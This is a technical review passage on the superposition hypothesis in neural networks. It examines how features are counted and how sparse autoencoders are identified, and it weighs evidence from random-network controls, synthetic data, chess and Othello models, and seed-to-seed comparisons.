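The recovery-based definition doesn't by itself require more features than dimensions. For example, two features at 60 degrees to each other in a plane satisfy it. Shi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the packing degree, which is the size of the largest superposed set on the list divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, the packing degree is 2 for ReLU readouts when the features are rare enough, and 0 for linear readouts.

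A count of features must specify which readouts are allowed. Suppose that a layer with one dimension stores four on/off features as h = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃ + 8f₄. Each combination of features gives a different whole number from 0 to 15, so a readout that computes the binary digits of h recovers all four exactly. The directions overlap and the packing degree is 4, even if each feature is on half the time. Adding features with coefficients 16, 32 and so on can raise the packing degree without limit, as long as h has unlimited precision. So if any readout is allowed, the claim that a layer has more features than dimensions is about as empty as it is when any function may count as a feature. A natural restriction is to allow only readouts that the next layer could perform, such as a linear map followed by a ReLU. This is also an auxiliary assumption, since several later layers together could do more.

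Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks in their survey. The main thing missing is a list of features. Sparse autoencoders can't supply a count, because researchers choose the number of latents. The survey describes a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which the sum of three neurons' activations in a language model picked out one compound word almost perfectly, while each neuron alone also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, but noted that proving it by counting would require showing more features than neurons, which they did not attempt.

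It is much easier to show that a packing degree is above 1 than to show that it is 1 or less. For a layer with 768 dimensions, one readout that recovers 769 overlapping features from a given list would show that it is above 1. Showing that it is 1 or less requires a proof that no permitted readout recovers more than 768 features on the list, so the failure of one readout is not enough. The limit on summed R² comes close to such a proof for linear readouts of uncorrelated features. For a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is closer to what networks do, Shi and colleagues list the corresponding limit as an open problem. Even a complete proof would cover only the features on the list.

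### A forecasting network with no sign of superposition

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports a negative result that one might expect to count against the hypothesis. Yıldırım studied PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as traffic, weather and electricity use. He cut it down to a single layer, which forecast about as well as the published version on most benchmarks, and trained sparse autoencoders on its 32 to 256 neurons. The autoencoders had between half and four times as many latents as there were neurons.

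Yıldırım set out three signs that strong superposition should produce. First, larger dictionaries should find more features and so improve forecasts made from the rebuilt activations, but making the dictionary eight times larger changed the forecasting error by only 0.214% on average. Second, most of the extra latents should be in use, but on the traffic data, more than half of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated at three of the four forecast lengths. Third, changing a prominent latent should change the forecast, but multiplying one by five moved the forecasts by an average of only about 0.03, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

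These results are weaker than they look. Even the smallest dictionary raised the forecasting error by at most 3.3%, and on several benchmarks it slightly lowered it, so the larger dictionaries had almost no room to do better. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately. On the seven benchmarks other than traffic, at least 93% of the latents in the largest dictionary were active at some point. Someone who counts active latents as features could take this as evidence of nearly four times as many features as neurons. Yıldırım correctly answers that activity alone isn't diagnostic, but the same is largely true of inactivity.

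The choice of layer also matters. Yıldırım studied the widest part of the network, where the pressure to share dimensions should be weakest, and argues that finding no superposition even there is evidence about the whole network. This inference seems backwards, because a network with room to spare in its widest layer could still crowd features together in its residual stream, which is half as wide.

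Yıldırım acknowledges that other ways of training the autoencoders might find more structure, and claims only that good forecasts do not need superposition, not that the network has none. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that concluding that superposition is absent would require evidence from counting features. Even proof that it is absent would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts superposition only when a network has more features to represent than dimensions. Yıldırım suspects that these forecasting tasks involve fewer features than the network has dimensions.

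### Readable and used

Even a packing degree well above 1 would not show that the network uses its features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of input features, with a small error, from a layer with random, untrained weights. Each AND is on when both features in the pair are on, and a thousand input features have 499,500 such pairs. The result requires that only a few input features are active at once and that the layer is wide enough, but the required width grows far more slowly than the number of ANDs.

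The readout for features A and B compares two groups of neurons. It gives a positive weight to neurons whose random input weights for A and B have the same sign, and a negative weight to the others. When A and B are both on, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the first group responds more strongly on average. When at most one is on, the two groups respond equally on average, so the weighted sum is close to zero.

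The theorem applies to very wide layers and may not hold at realistic sizes. For a related network designed by hand, Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in the required width is about 25 billion for a million input features. Still, something similar seems to happen in practice. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain Marks's finding that probes on language models can read arbitrary XORs of two concepts (properties that are on when exactly one of the two is). They conclude that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept, and for the same reason they are cautious about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders the model uses.

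Evidence that a network uses a feature has to come from interventions, such as the experiments Shi and colleagues describe on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A later layer may also use a feature without recovering its value precisely enough to meet a researcher's standard for readability.

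One might therefore try to count only the features that a network uses. Shi and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a causal test alone doesn't determine how many features there are. Rescaled or repeated versions of one direction could all pass the test, and so could mixtures of directions. For example, if changing the "cat" direction and changing the "car" direction both affect the output, changing their sum probably does too.

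## The objection that any activations can be described as superposed features

Without a list of features to count, researchers usually let a sparse autoencoder propose one. Critics reply that such a list is always available, whatever the network does. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any set of activation vectors has a perfectly sparse description, because a dictionary can include one atom for each vector.
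2. Within a single overcomplete dictionary, every activation vector has infinitely many decompositions.
3. Different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well.
4. So the existence of a sparse decomposition shows nothing about the network.

The first two premises are mathematical facts. The third is true in some cases and provably false in others. The conclusion is too strong, because many sets of activations have no small dictionary that stays sparse on new inputs.

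### One atom per activation vector

Suppose a researcher records a million activation vectors and makes each one an atom in a dictionary. Each atom then describes its own vector exactly, so only one latent is active per input. The same method works on a million vectors of random noise, so its success is not evidence of superposition.

The trick needs as many atoms as vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, therefore treat an upper limit on dictionary size as essential. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders use far fewer atoms than vectors. For example, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained an autoencoder with 131,072 atoms on about 123 million activation vectors from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. With over 900 vectors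 per atom, it cannot have given each vector its own atom. It could still have given one to each cluster of similar vectors, but that works only if the vectors form clusters, and noise does not.

### Many decompositions of one vector

Let D be the matrix whose n columns are the atoms, each of length 1. An activation vector is then h = Dc, where the list of coefficients c is called a code. The codes that produce the zero vector form the null space of D, and adding one of them to c leaves h unchanged. With 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, the null space has at least 9,000 dimensions. In the pentagon example, the five arrows add up to zero, so raising all five features by the same amount doesn't change the activation vector.

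But nearly all of these codes use a great many atoms. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) note in *Decomposing Activations into Features* that one can typically write an activation vector as a combination of any m features, even arbitrary ones. Researchers therefore look for codes with only a few active atoms. The null space is a serious problem only if a vector has several sparse codes.

Whether a vector can have several equally sparse codes depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that can be combined, with nonzero coefficients, to give zero. If a vector has a code with k active atoms, and k is less than half the spark, every other code for it has more active atoms. If two codes a and b, each with at most k active atoms, gave the same vector, then a − b would combine at most 2k atoms to give zero. Since 2k is less than the spark, all the coefficients in a − b must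 be zero, so the two codes are the same.

The pentagon has a spark of 3, because no two of its arrows are parallel but any three arrows in a plane are linearly dependent. The guarantee therefore covers at most one active feature. This fits the earlier finding that features 1 and 3 together can produce the same vector as feature 2 alone.

In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, and Garfinkle and Hillar's results imply that almost every dictionary reaches this maximum. So in 1,000 dimensions, almost every dictionary gives unique codes for up to 500 active features. But training does not pick dictionaries at random, and finding the spark of a given one is computationally intractable at this size. Researchers can much more easily compute its coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. Zhang and Ge (2024), in *New results on sparse representations in unions of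 orthonormal bases*, credit Donoho and Elad with the general lower bound on the spark, which is

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

The proof is short. If s atoms are dependent, take the one with the largest coefficient. The other s − 1 atoms have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. Combining this bound with the previous result, a code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

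Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when there are more atoms than dimensions. The Welch bound gives its minimum:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, this is √(9,000 / (1,000 × 9,999)), or about 0.03. The coherence guarantee then covers at most 17 active features, and usually fewer.

| Guarantee for 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions | Active features covered |
|---|---|
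| Spark at its maximum of 1,001 | 500 |
| Coherence at its minimum of 0.03 | 17 |
| Coherence of typical random directions, about 0.18 | 3 |
| Coherence of 0.9, because two atoms nearly coincide | 1 |

The largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged just under 300 active latents per token. The coherence guarantee would cover 300 only if the layer had more than 350,000 dimensions.

A code outside the guarantee may still be unique. Coherence depends only on the pair of atoms that overlaps most, and *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (2009) notes that dictionaries with the same coherence can differ widely. In some, every pair overlaps equally, while in others a single pair accounts for the whole value. Results that hold with high probability, rather than in every case, allow many more active features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues,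 2025) uses the standard result of this kind from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovery is possible when m exceeds some constant times k·log(n/k). If the constant were 1, this would allow about 280 active features in the example.

All these limits assume that the code reproduces the activation vector exactly and that the dictionary is known. Sparse autoencoders meet neither condition. The reconstructions of Claude's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and allowing that much error can admit many codes that exact reconstruction would rule out. The dictionary is also an estimate, and Klindt and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that we know the true directions.

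### Six atoms or nine

In Smith's example of coloured shapes, two different dictionaries perfectly reconstruct the same model activations. Each object the model represents is red, blue or green and is a circle, triangle or square. One dictionary has six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. The other has nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle", with one active at a time.

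Suppose that the layer has six dimensions and that the directions for the three colours and three shapes are all at right angles. There is no superposition under the six-atom description. But the nine colour-shape combinations outnumber the dimensions, their directions overlap, and a ReLU readout can recover each one exactly. For example, subtracting 1 from the sum of the "red" and "circle" values, then applying the ReLU, gives 1 for red circles and 0 for everything else. So the nine-atom list passes the recovery-based test for superposition, with a packing degree of 1.5.

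If the correct dictionary has six atoms, sparsity favours the wrong one here. The nine-atom code has one active latent instead of two, and its total activation, which the usual training penalty measures, is about 1.41 instead of 2. The dictionaries differ more in size as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with three values each need 30 atoms if each value has its own atom, but 59,049 if each combination does.

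Even a single dictionary can allow several equally sparse explanations, according to an argument from an online forum for alignment research. Suppose the dictionary contains atoms f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ points along f₂ − αf₁ for some number α. Ignoring the rescaling of f₃ to length 1,

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both codes have two active atoms and give exactly the same vector, so we can't use sparsity or reconstruction error to choose between them. An autoencoder's encoder outputs one of them, but someone could train a different encoder for the same atoms that outputs the other.

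The three atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature. The forum argument also includes a real example from a public autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, in which three latents approximately satisfied the relation with α = 0.01. Automatically written labels for one pair of latents were about symbols, while those for the other pair included expressing inability. However, when α is that small, f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction, so the example may show only that two near-duplicate latents received different labels. That would be a problem with the labels more than with the decomposition.

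### When the activations determine the dictionary

Rival dictionaries don't always exist. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, study data generated by an unknown dictionary with at most k active atoms per sample. If k is less than half the dictionary's spark and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary with the same number of atoms that codes the data equally sparsely must match the original except in the order and scale of its atoms.

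Geometry partly explains why. Vectors in which only features A and B are active lie in the plane that contains both directions, and vectors in which only A and C are active lie in another plane. In three or more dimensions, the two planes normally meet only along A's direction. With data from enough combinations, one can therefore identify each direction separately.

The theorems can require a lot of data. With random strengths, k + 1 samples for every possible combination of k features are enough. That means 135 samples for ten features with two active at a time, but about 5 × 10⁵⁴ for 10,000 features with 17 active. The theorem is therefore no help at realistic sizes, though it doesn't rule out recovery there, since far fewer samples may be enough.

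Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data, with errors in the recovered atoms that grow in proportion to the noise. Their theorem also requires fewer combinations. It covers the coloured shapes if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, as they would if some reds were more vivid than others. Red circles then fill part of a plane, and a single "red circle" atom covers only one line in it. Sixteen suitably varied examples of each of the nine combinations, 144 in all, are enough to determine the six original directions.

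This guarantee is for a dictionary with exactly six atoms. With seven, it covers only four of the six directions, however many examples there are. With eight it covers two, and with nine it covers none. This matters in practice because nobody knows the right size for an autoencoder.

Practical results can be better than the theorems guarantee. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half as many numbers. The matrix mixed the original features, much as superposition would. The dictionary learned from the compressed data looked random, but when the researchers correlated its codes with the original patches, they recovered the striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Garfinkle and Hillar add that several algorithms find such patterns in different image collections. We would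 not expect this agreement if the choice of dictionary were arbitrary.

### Optimal autoencoders with the wrong features

These theorems concern any dictionary that is sparse enough, and leave open whether training a sparse autoencoder will find it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified autoencoder that uses the same directions for its readouts and its atoms, with no constants and no sparsity penalty. They prove that if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an optimal autoencoder has the right atoms but can still output the wrong feature values. In one of their examples, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

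| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Autoencoder's latents | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Another code for the same vector | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Part of the failure is unavoidable, because no method could recover the true feature values from the activation vector. As with the pentagon, subtracting 0.3 from every feature leaves the vector unchanged. But the autoencoder also fails to find the code in the last row, which reproduces the vector exactly with two active features, and the code it finds instead does not reproduce the vector.

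Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder does recover the features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together. If the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is also unique. This sparsity condition is much stricter than the usual one that few features are active at once. A language model with hundreds of active features per token would be far from meeting it.

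Tang and colleagues cover a wider family, in which the readouts and the atoms can differ, and find that some solutions reach zero error without recovering any true feature. For example, any m perpendicular directions and their m opposites can serve as both readouts and atoms. For each opposite pair, the ReLU keeps the positive reading and removes the negative one, and adding up the results rebuilds every vector exactly. There are infinitely many such sets, and they need not be related to the network's features.

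Up to half the latents in this construction are active at once, so it is hardly sparse. The theorem concerns only reconstruction error, so it shows how much depends on the pressure towards sparsity. Even with that pressure, training can get stuck. Tang and colleagues describe an autoencoder in which one latent responds to two unrelated features while another never activates. A better solution exists, but small changes to the readouts alone or to the atoms alone don't improve the autoencoder.

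They also measured how well autoencoders with 16,000 latents recovered 1,000 known features from artificial data in 768 dimensions. Each feature was inactive 99% of the time, and it counted as found if some latent's cosine similarity to it exceeded 0.95. Autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest latents found about 84 to 85% of the features. A standard ReLU autoencoder found none, and its average best similarity was 0.205, while 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15.

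The 85% is impressive given that the dictionaries had sixteen times too many latents. The zero may exaggerate the failure, because the score compares each true direction with an autoencoder's readout weights instead of its atoms. The best readout for a feature need not point along the feature's direction, since it may have to avoid picking up other features. The spread in scores still shows that an autoencoder's design can matter a great deal when the data contain true features to find.

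Tang and colleagues' remedy requires the researcher to know some features in advance, and ties some latents to those features' directions. On the artificial data, this raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for one of the better types.

Klindt and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the autoencoder's encoder, which is one matrix followed by a ReLU. They argue that this is too simple to find the best sparse code, even when one exists, and cite work in which more powerful encoders recovered codes better. They suggest that this may explain why separately trained autoencoders often learn different features. If so, these differences are weaker evidence against superposition than they appear, though a defender of the hypothesis could use the same explanation to excuse almost any failure.

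### Sparsity on new inputs

The other reply to the objection doesn't require a unique dictionary. Fourier analysis lets us write any recording of a sound as a sum of pure tones, so we learn nothing about a particular sound from the existence of such a sum. But the number of tones needed is informative, because it differs between sounds. A steady flute note needs only a few, while the hiss of a detuned radio needs a great many.

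Sparse autoencoders learn their atoms from data, unlike Fourier analysis, which fixes its tones in advance. The comparable test is therefore whether a dictionary with a limited number of atoms stays sparse and accurate on inputs that played no part in training. There is a limit to how well any dictionary can do this on structureless data. Suppose that a new activation vector points in a random direction in m dimensions. For one particular set of k atoms, the chance that they account for a share s or more of its squared length is at most

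(sm/k)^(k/2) × ((1 − s)/(1 − k/m))^((m − k)/2)

when s is larger than k/m. Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose k atoms from n gives a limit on the chance that any k atoms do so well. The table shows the share at which this limit reaches 1 for m = 1,000. Much higher shares are extremely unlikely, whatever the dictionary.

| Active atoms | Dictionary of 10,000 | Dictionary of 1,000,000 |
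|---|---|---|
| 17 | 27% | 38% |
| 50 | 57% | 74% |
| 100 | 79% | 93% |

If a dictionary of 10,000 atoms accounted for 95% of new activation vectors with 17 active atoms, the activations would have to be highly structured. With a million atoms and 100 active, 95% would be barely above the maximum possible for structureless data. The objection is therefore stronger against huge dictionaries with many active atoms, the kind researchers train on large models.

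The ceilings are generous because they assume the best possible dictionary and choice of atoms, which no autoencoder is likely to find. But they also assume that all directions are equally common. In real networks, activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any method can exploit this without finding sparse features. Researchers therefore also need controls that match the overall statistics of real activations, such as activations from networks with random weights.

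Description length puts the number of atoms, their sparsity and the accuracy of the fit on a single scale. It is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary, the code for each vector and any remaining error. Take a million vectors with 1,000 numbers each, stored at 8 bits per number:

| Description | Dictionary | Codes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | none | 8,000 million bits | 8,000 million bits |
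| One atom per vector | 8,000 million bits | at least 20 million bits | at least 8,020 million bits |
| 10,000 atoms, 17 active | 80 million bits | 314 million bits | 394 million bits |

The last row assumes an exact fit. Each code then takes about 178 bits to specify which atoms are active and 136 to give their strengths. This description is about a twentieth as long as the raw data, while giving each vector its own atom saves nothing. An inexact fit would need extra bits for the errors, so a dictionary can't score well just by ignoring part of the activations.

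Description length is the forum argument's recommended way to choose between equally sparse codes. If f₁ usually has a strength of about 1, a code that uses it at strength 4 needs more bits, because rare values take longer to write down. This breaks many ties, but which code is shorter depends on how the codes are written in bits.

For the coloured shapes, description length can favour either dictionary, depending on the coding scheme and the amount of data. If the code uses the rule that every object has one colour and one shape, both dictionaries need 3.17 bits per object, and the six-atom dictionary gives the shorter total description because it is smaller. If the code instead allows any two of the six atoms, the six-atom dictionary needs 3.91 bits per object. In that case, the nine-atom dictionary gives the shorter total description after about 780 objects, even though its three extra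 atoms take 576 bits at 32 bits per number.

### From the activations to the network

A sparse decomposition of activations shows nothing if there is no limit on the dictionary. But researchers can fix the number of atoms, the number active at once and the permitted error, and then test the dictionary on new inputs. Passing this test is informative because activations could fail it.

Passing the test is mainly evidence about the activations. Their structure may come from the text or images that the network receives, and training may have added little to it. Passing also does not show that later layers use the atoms, or that the layer has more features than dimensions. The nine-atom dictionary for coloured shapes would pass with perfect scores even on a network that stores colours and shapes at right angles and uses them separately. The narrower objection that a sparse decomposition alone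 does not establish superposition therefore still holds.

The premise that rival dictionaries fit equally well fails under stronger assumptions. One is that the activations are sparse sums of a limited number of directions, with little noise. The others are that the features occur in enough different combinations and strengths, that the researcher allows roughly the right number of atoms, and that training finds the sparsest solution. The first assumption is close to what the superposition hypothesis asserts, so a defender can't take it for granted. In principle, a researcher can avoid assuming it by checking Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions on the dictionary and codes they have found. If the conditions hold, every equally sparse dictionary of the same size is the same up to order, scale and noise. But nobody knows an efficient way to check these conditions in general, and nobody has checked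 them for a large language model.

Even if only one sparse dictionary fit the activations, researchers would still need to compare it with simpler descriptions. Hänni and colleagues considered the possibility that a layer has fewer features than dimensions, in which case methods related to principal component analysis should find them. They proposed fixing most of a trained network's weights, then resetting and retraining the weights on either side of one layer. Researchers could then check whether sparse autoencoders or the methods for few features find the same features before and after retraining. The results could count against either hypothesis, unlike those from fitting a single dictionary to a single set of activations.

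## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks and known features

The main evidence for superposition in language models is that sparse autoencoders find latents that people can interpret. This supports the hypothesis only if such latents would be fewer or worse in a network without superposition. Researchers can't check this by removing superposition from a language model, so they have applied the same methods to random directions, networks with random weights and dictionaries with random atoms, where a trustworthy score should be low. They have also tested autoencoders on data and board games whose features they already knew.

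### Patterns in random directions

The problem predates the current interest in sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found one for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions in activation space (82%), but for only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%).

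The patterns were real, but they came from the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The patterns also changed from one collection of text to another. One neuron's top examples were questions about the meaning of songs in one collection, sentences beginning with a date in another, and people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in a third. A label based on only one of these collections would have seemed convincing but been wrong. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

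### Networks with random weights

A more demanding test is whether a description predicts where a latent activates in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the original models and of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the latent.

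The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest of these models, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were further apart in small models. As a check, Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's usual starting vector in a trained model with noise that was new each time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The score can therefore be low, but random weights alone did not make it low.

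The latents differed more than their scores. Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. One latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the name of a lighting company. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had descriptions that predicted their activations well. Single-token latents are easy to describe, so an average score doesn't show this difference.

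A random network can hold its tokens in superposition. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has about 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If each token has a random starting direction, two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.016, and the largest of 50,000 overlaps with a given token would be only about 0.07. A dot product with a threshold is therefore enough to identify which token is present. When an autoencoder gives "Stark" its own latent, that latent matches a direction that exists in the random network, although training didn't create it. Using a random network as a control can therefore separate learned features from unlearned ones, but it can't show whether superposition is present.

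Heap and colleagues consider two sources for the sparse structure in random networks. It may come from the text. If an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …

which is again a sparse sum with the same feature values. Alternatively, the random network may create the structure itself. When they passed artificial sparse data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU, autoencoders could describe the two outputs about equally sparsely, even though the inputs had differed a great deal. They leave open which source matters more in transformers.

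### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the atoms at random directions. In another, they let training move each atom, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the readout weights, which largely determine when each latent activates. The table gives results for autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

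| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Readouts fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately a single latent, chosen for the task, detects a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.50. For the editing score, the researchers swap latents so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, and check that it still outputs French as the language spoken in Paris.

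Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. They compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained version did better in their own significance tests in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs per version.

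The baseline with atoms near random directions is also not fully random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. That is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. Editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68 as the researchers raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.90 and then 0.95, and the score was about 0.56 with fixed atoms. The learned directions seem to matter for editing, at least in this layer.

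In other layers, the editing score barely differs between trained and frozen dictionaries. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

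The result for interpretability is more damaging. The same kind of description test gave an average score of 0.90 for the trained latents and 0.88 for those with near-random atoms. But a description concerns when a latent activates, which depends on the readout weights, and these were still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the readout weights at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. So the score falls when the readouts are random but barely changes when the atoms are near-random. This is a problem for testing the superposition hypothesis, which is largely a claim about directions, because the atoms are the autoencoder's estimate of those directions.

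### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known features from synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, then generated activation vectors with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct level of sparsity and 3,200 latents, matching the number of features. They counted a feature as found if at least one latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

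When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes the number of active latents only on average, explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Two other designs did about as badly. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly the 20 largest latents on every input, found 99.9% of the features. The features were therefore recoverable, and the training methods caused the failures. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

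The 67% was not good evidence, because a dictionary could explain this much of the variance in pure noise. The earlier formula for structureless data gives a ceiling of about 97% for 20 active atoms out of 3,200 in 100 dimensions. For the Gemma autoencoders, the ceiling is about 73%, and the trained version reached 85%. That indicates structure, but perhaps only that real activations vary more along some directions than others, or that they form clusters. A weekend experiment reported in *stefanhex's shortform* sorted activation vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders. The experimenter did not take the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

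The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike features in real text. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma either, where versions with frozen parts again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one.

### Chess and Othello

Board games are a test case between artificial data and language. A network trained on lists of moves is never shown the board, but it has to track the pieces to predict legal moves, and researchers can list exactly what it must track. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used networks with 512 dimensions and listed properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They measured coverage by finding the latent that best detected each property and averaging the F1 scores, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. They also tried to rebuild whole boards from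 latents that were at least 95% reliable as signs of some property.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess boards rebuilt | Othello coverage | Othello boards rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the random network does much worse, as a control should. This is probably because the position of a piece depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a network has to compute it, whereas a word like "Stark" is already in the input. Autoencoders can therefore find something a network learned in training, and the results on Pythia don't show otherwise.

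The autoencoders also missed many board properties. Linear probes, which have the advantage of training on labelled examples, could read nearly every property from the same layer. The autoencoders rebuilt boards fairly well without having a good latent for each square and piece. Some latents responded to common arrangements of pieces, and several of these together can reveal a board even if none responds specifically to a knight on f3. Coverage doesn't show whether the network divides up the board differently from the researchers' list or the autoencoder divides it up differently from the network.

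The superposition hypothesis requires a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. The probes come closer than the autoencoders to showing this, because they test for named properties that nobody chose by looking at latents. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 properties, or 736 without pawns on the first and last ranks, where they can't stand. Both counts exceed the network's 512 dimensions. However, the properties depend on each other, because a square holds at most one piece. A high average F1 score also doesn't show that every property meets a strict standard or that the network uses each one separately.

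### Other seeds and other sizes

If autoencoders found a network's true features, two of them should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. Only 42% of pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their readouts and their atoms. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

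Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, though on average less so than the shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was good at predicting when it would activate. Whether an autoencoder learns a particular interpretable latent can therefore depend on the random seed chosen before training.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. One might expect the opposite if the network has far more features than a dictionary has room for and each run finds a different sample, since a larger dictionary should find more of them. The result doesn't rule out this explanation, because the extra latents may go to ever rarer features, where two samples are least likely to agree. Part of the problem also lies in how people train autoencoders, since older ReLU autoencoders agreed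 more across seeds and longer training increased the overlap. Most designs tested on artificial data missed features that certainly existed, so the fault can lie with the autoencoder. Disagreement between seeds is good evidence that a single dictionary is not the complete list of features, but much weaker evidence that no such list exists. Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

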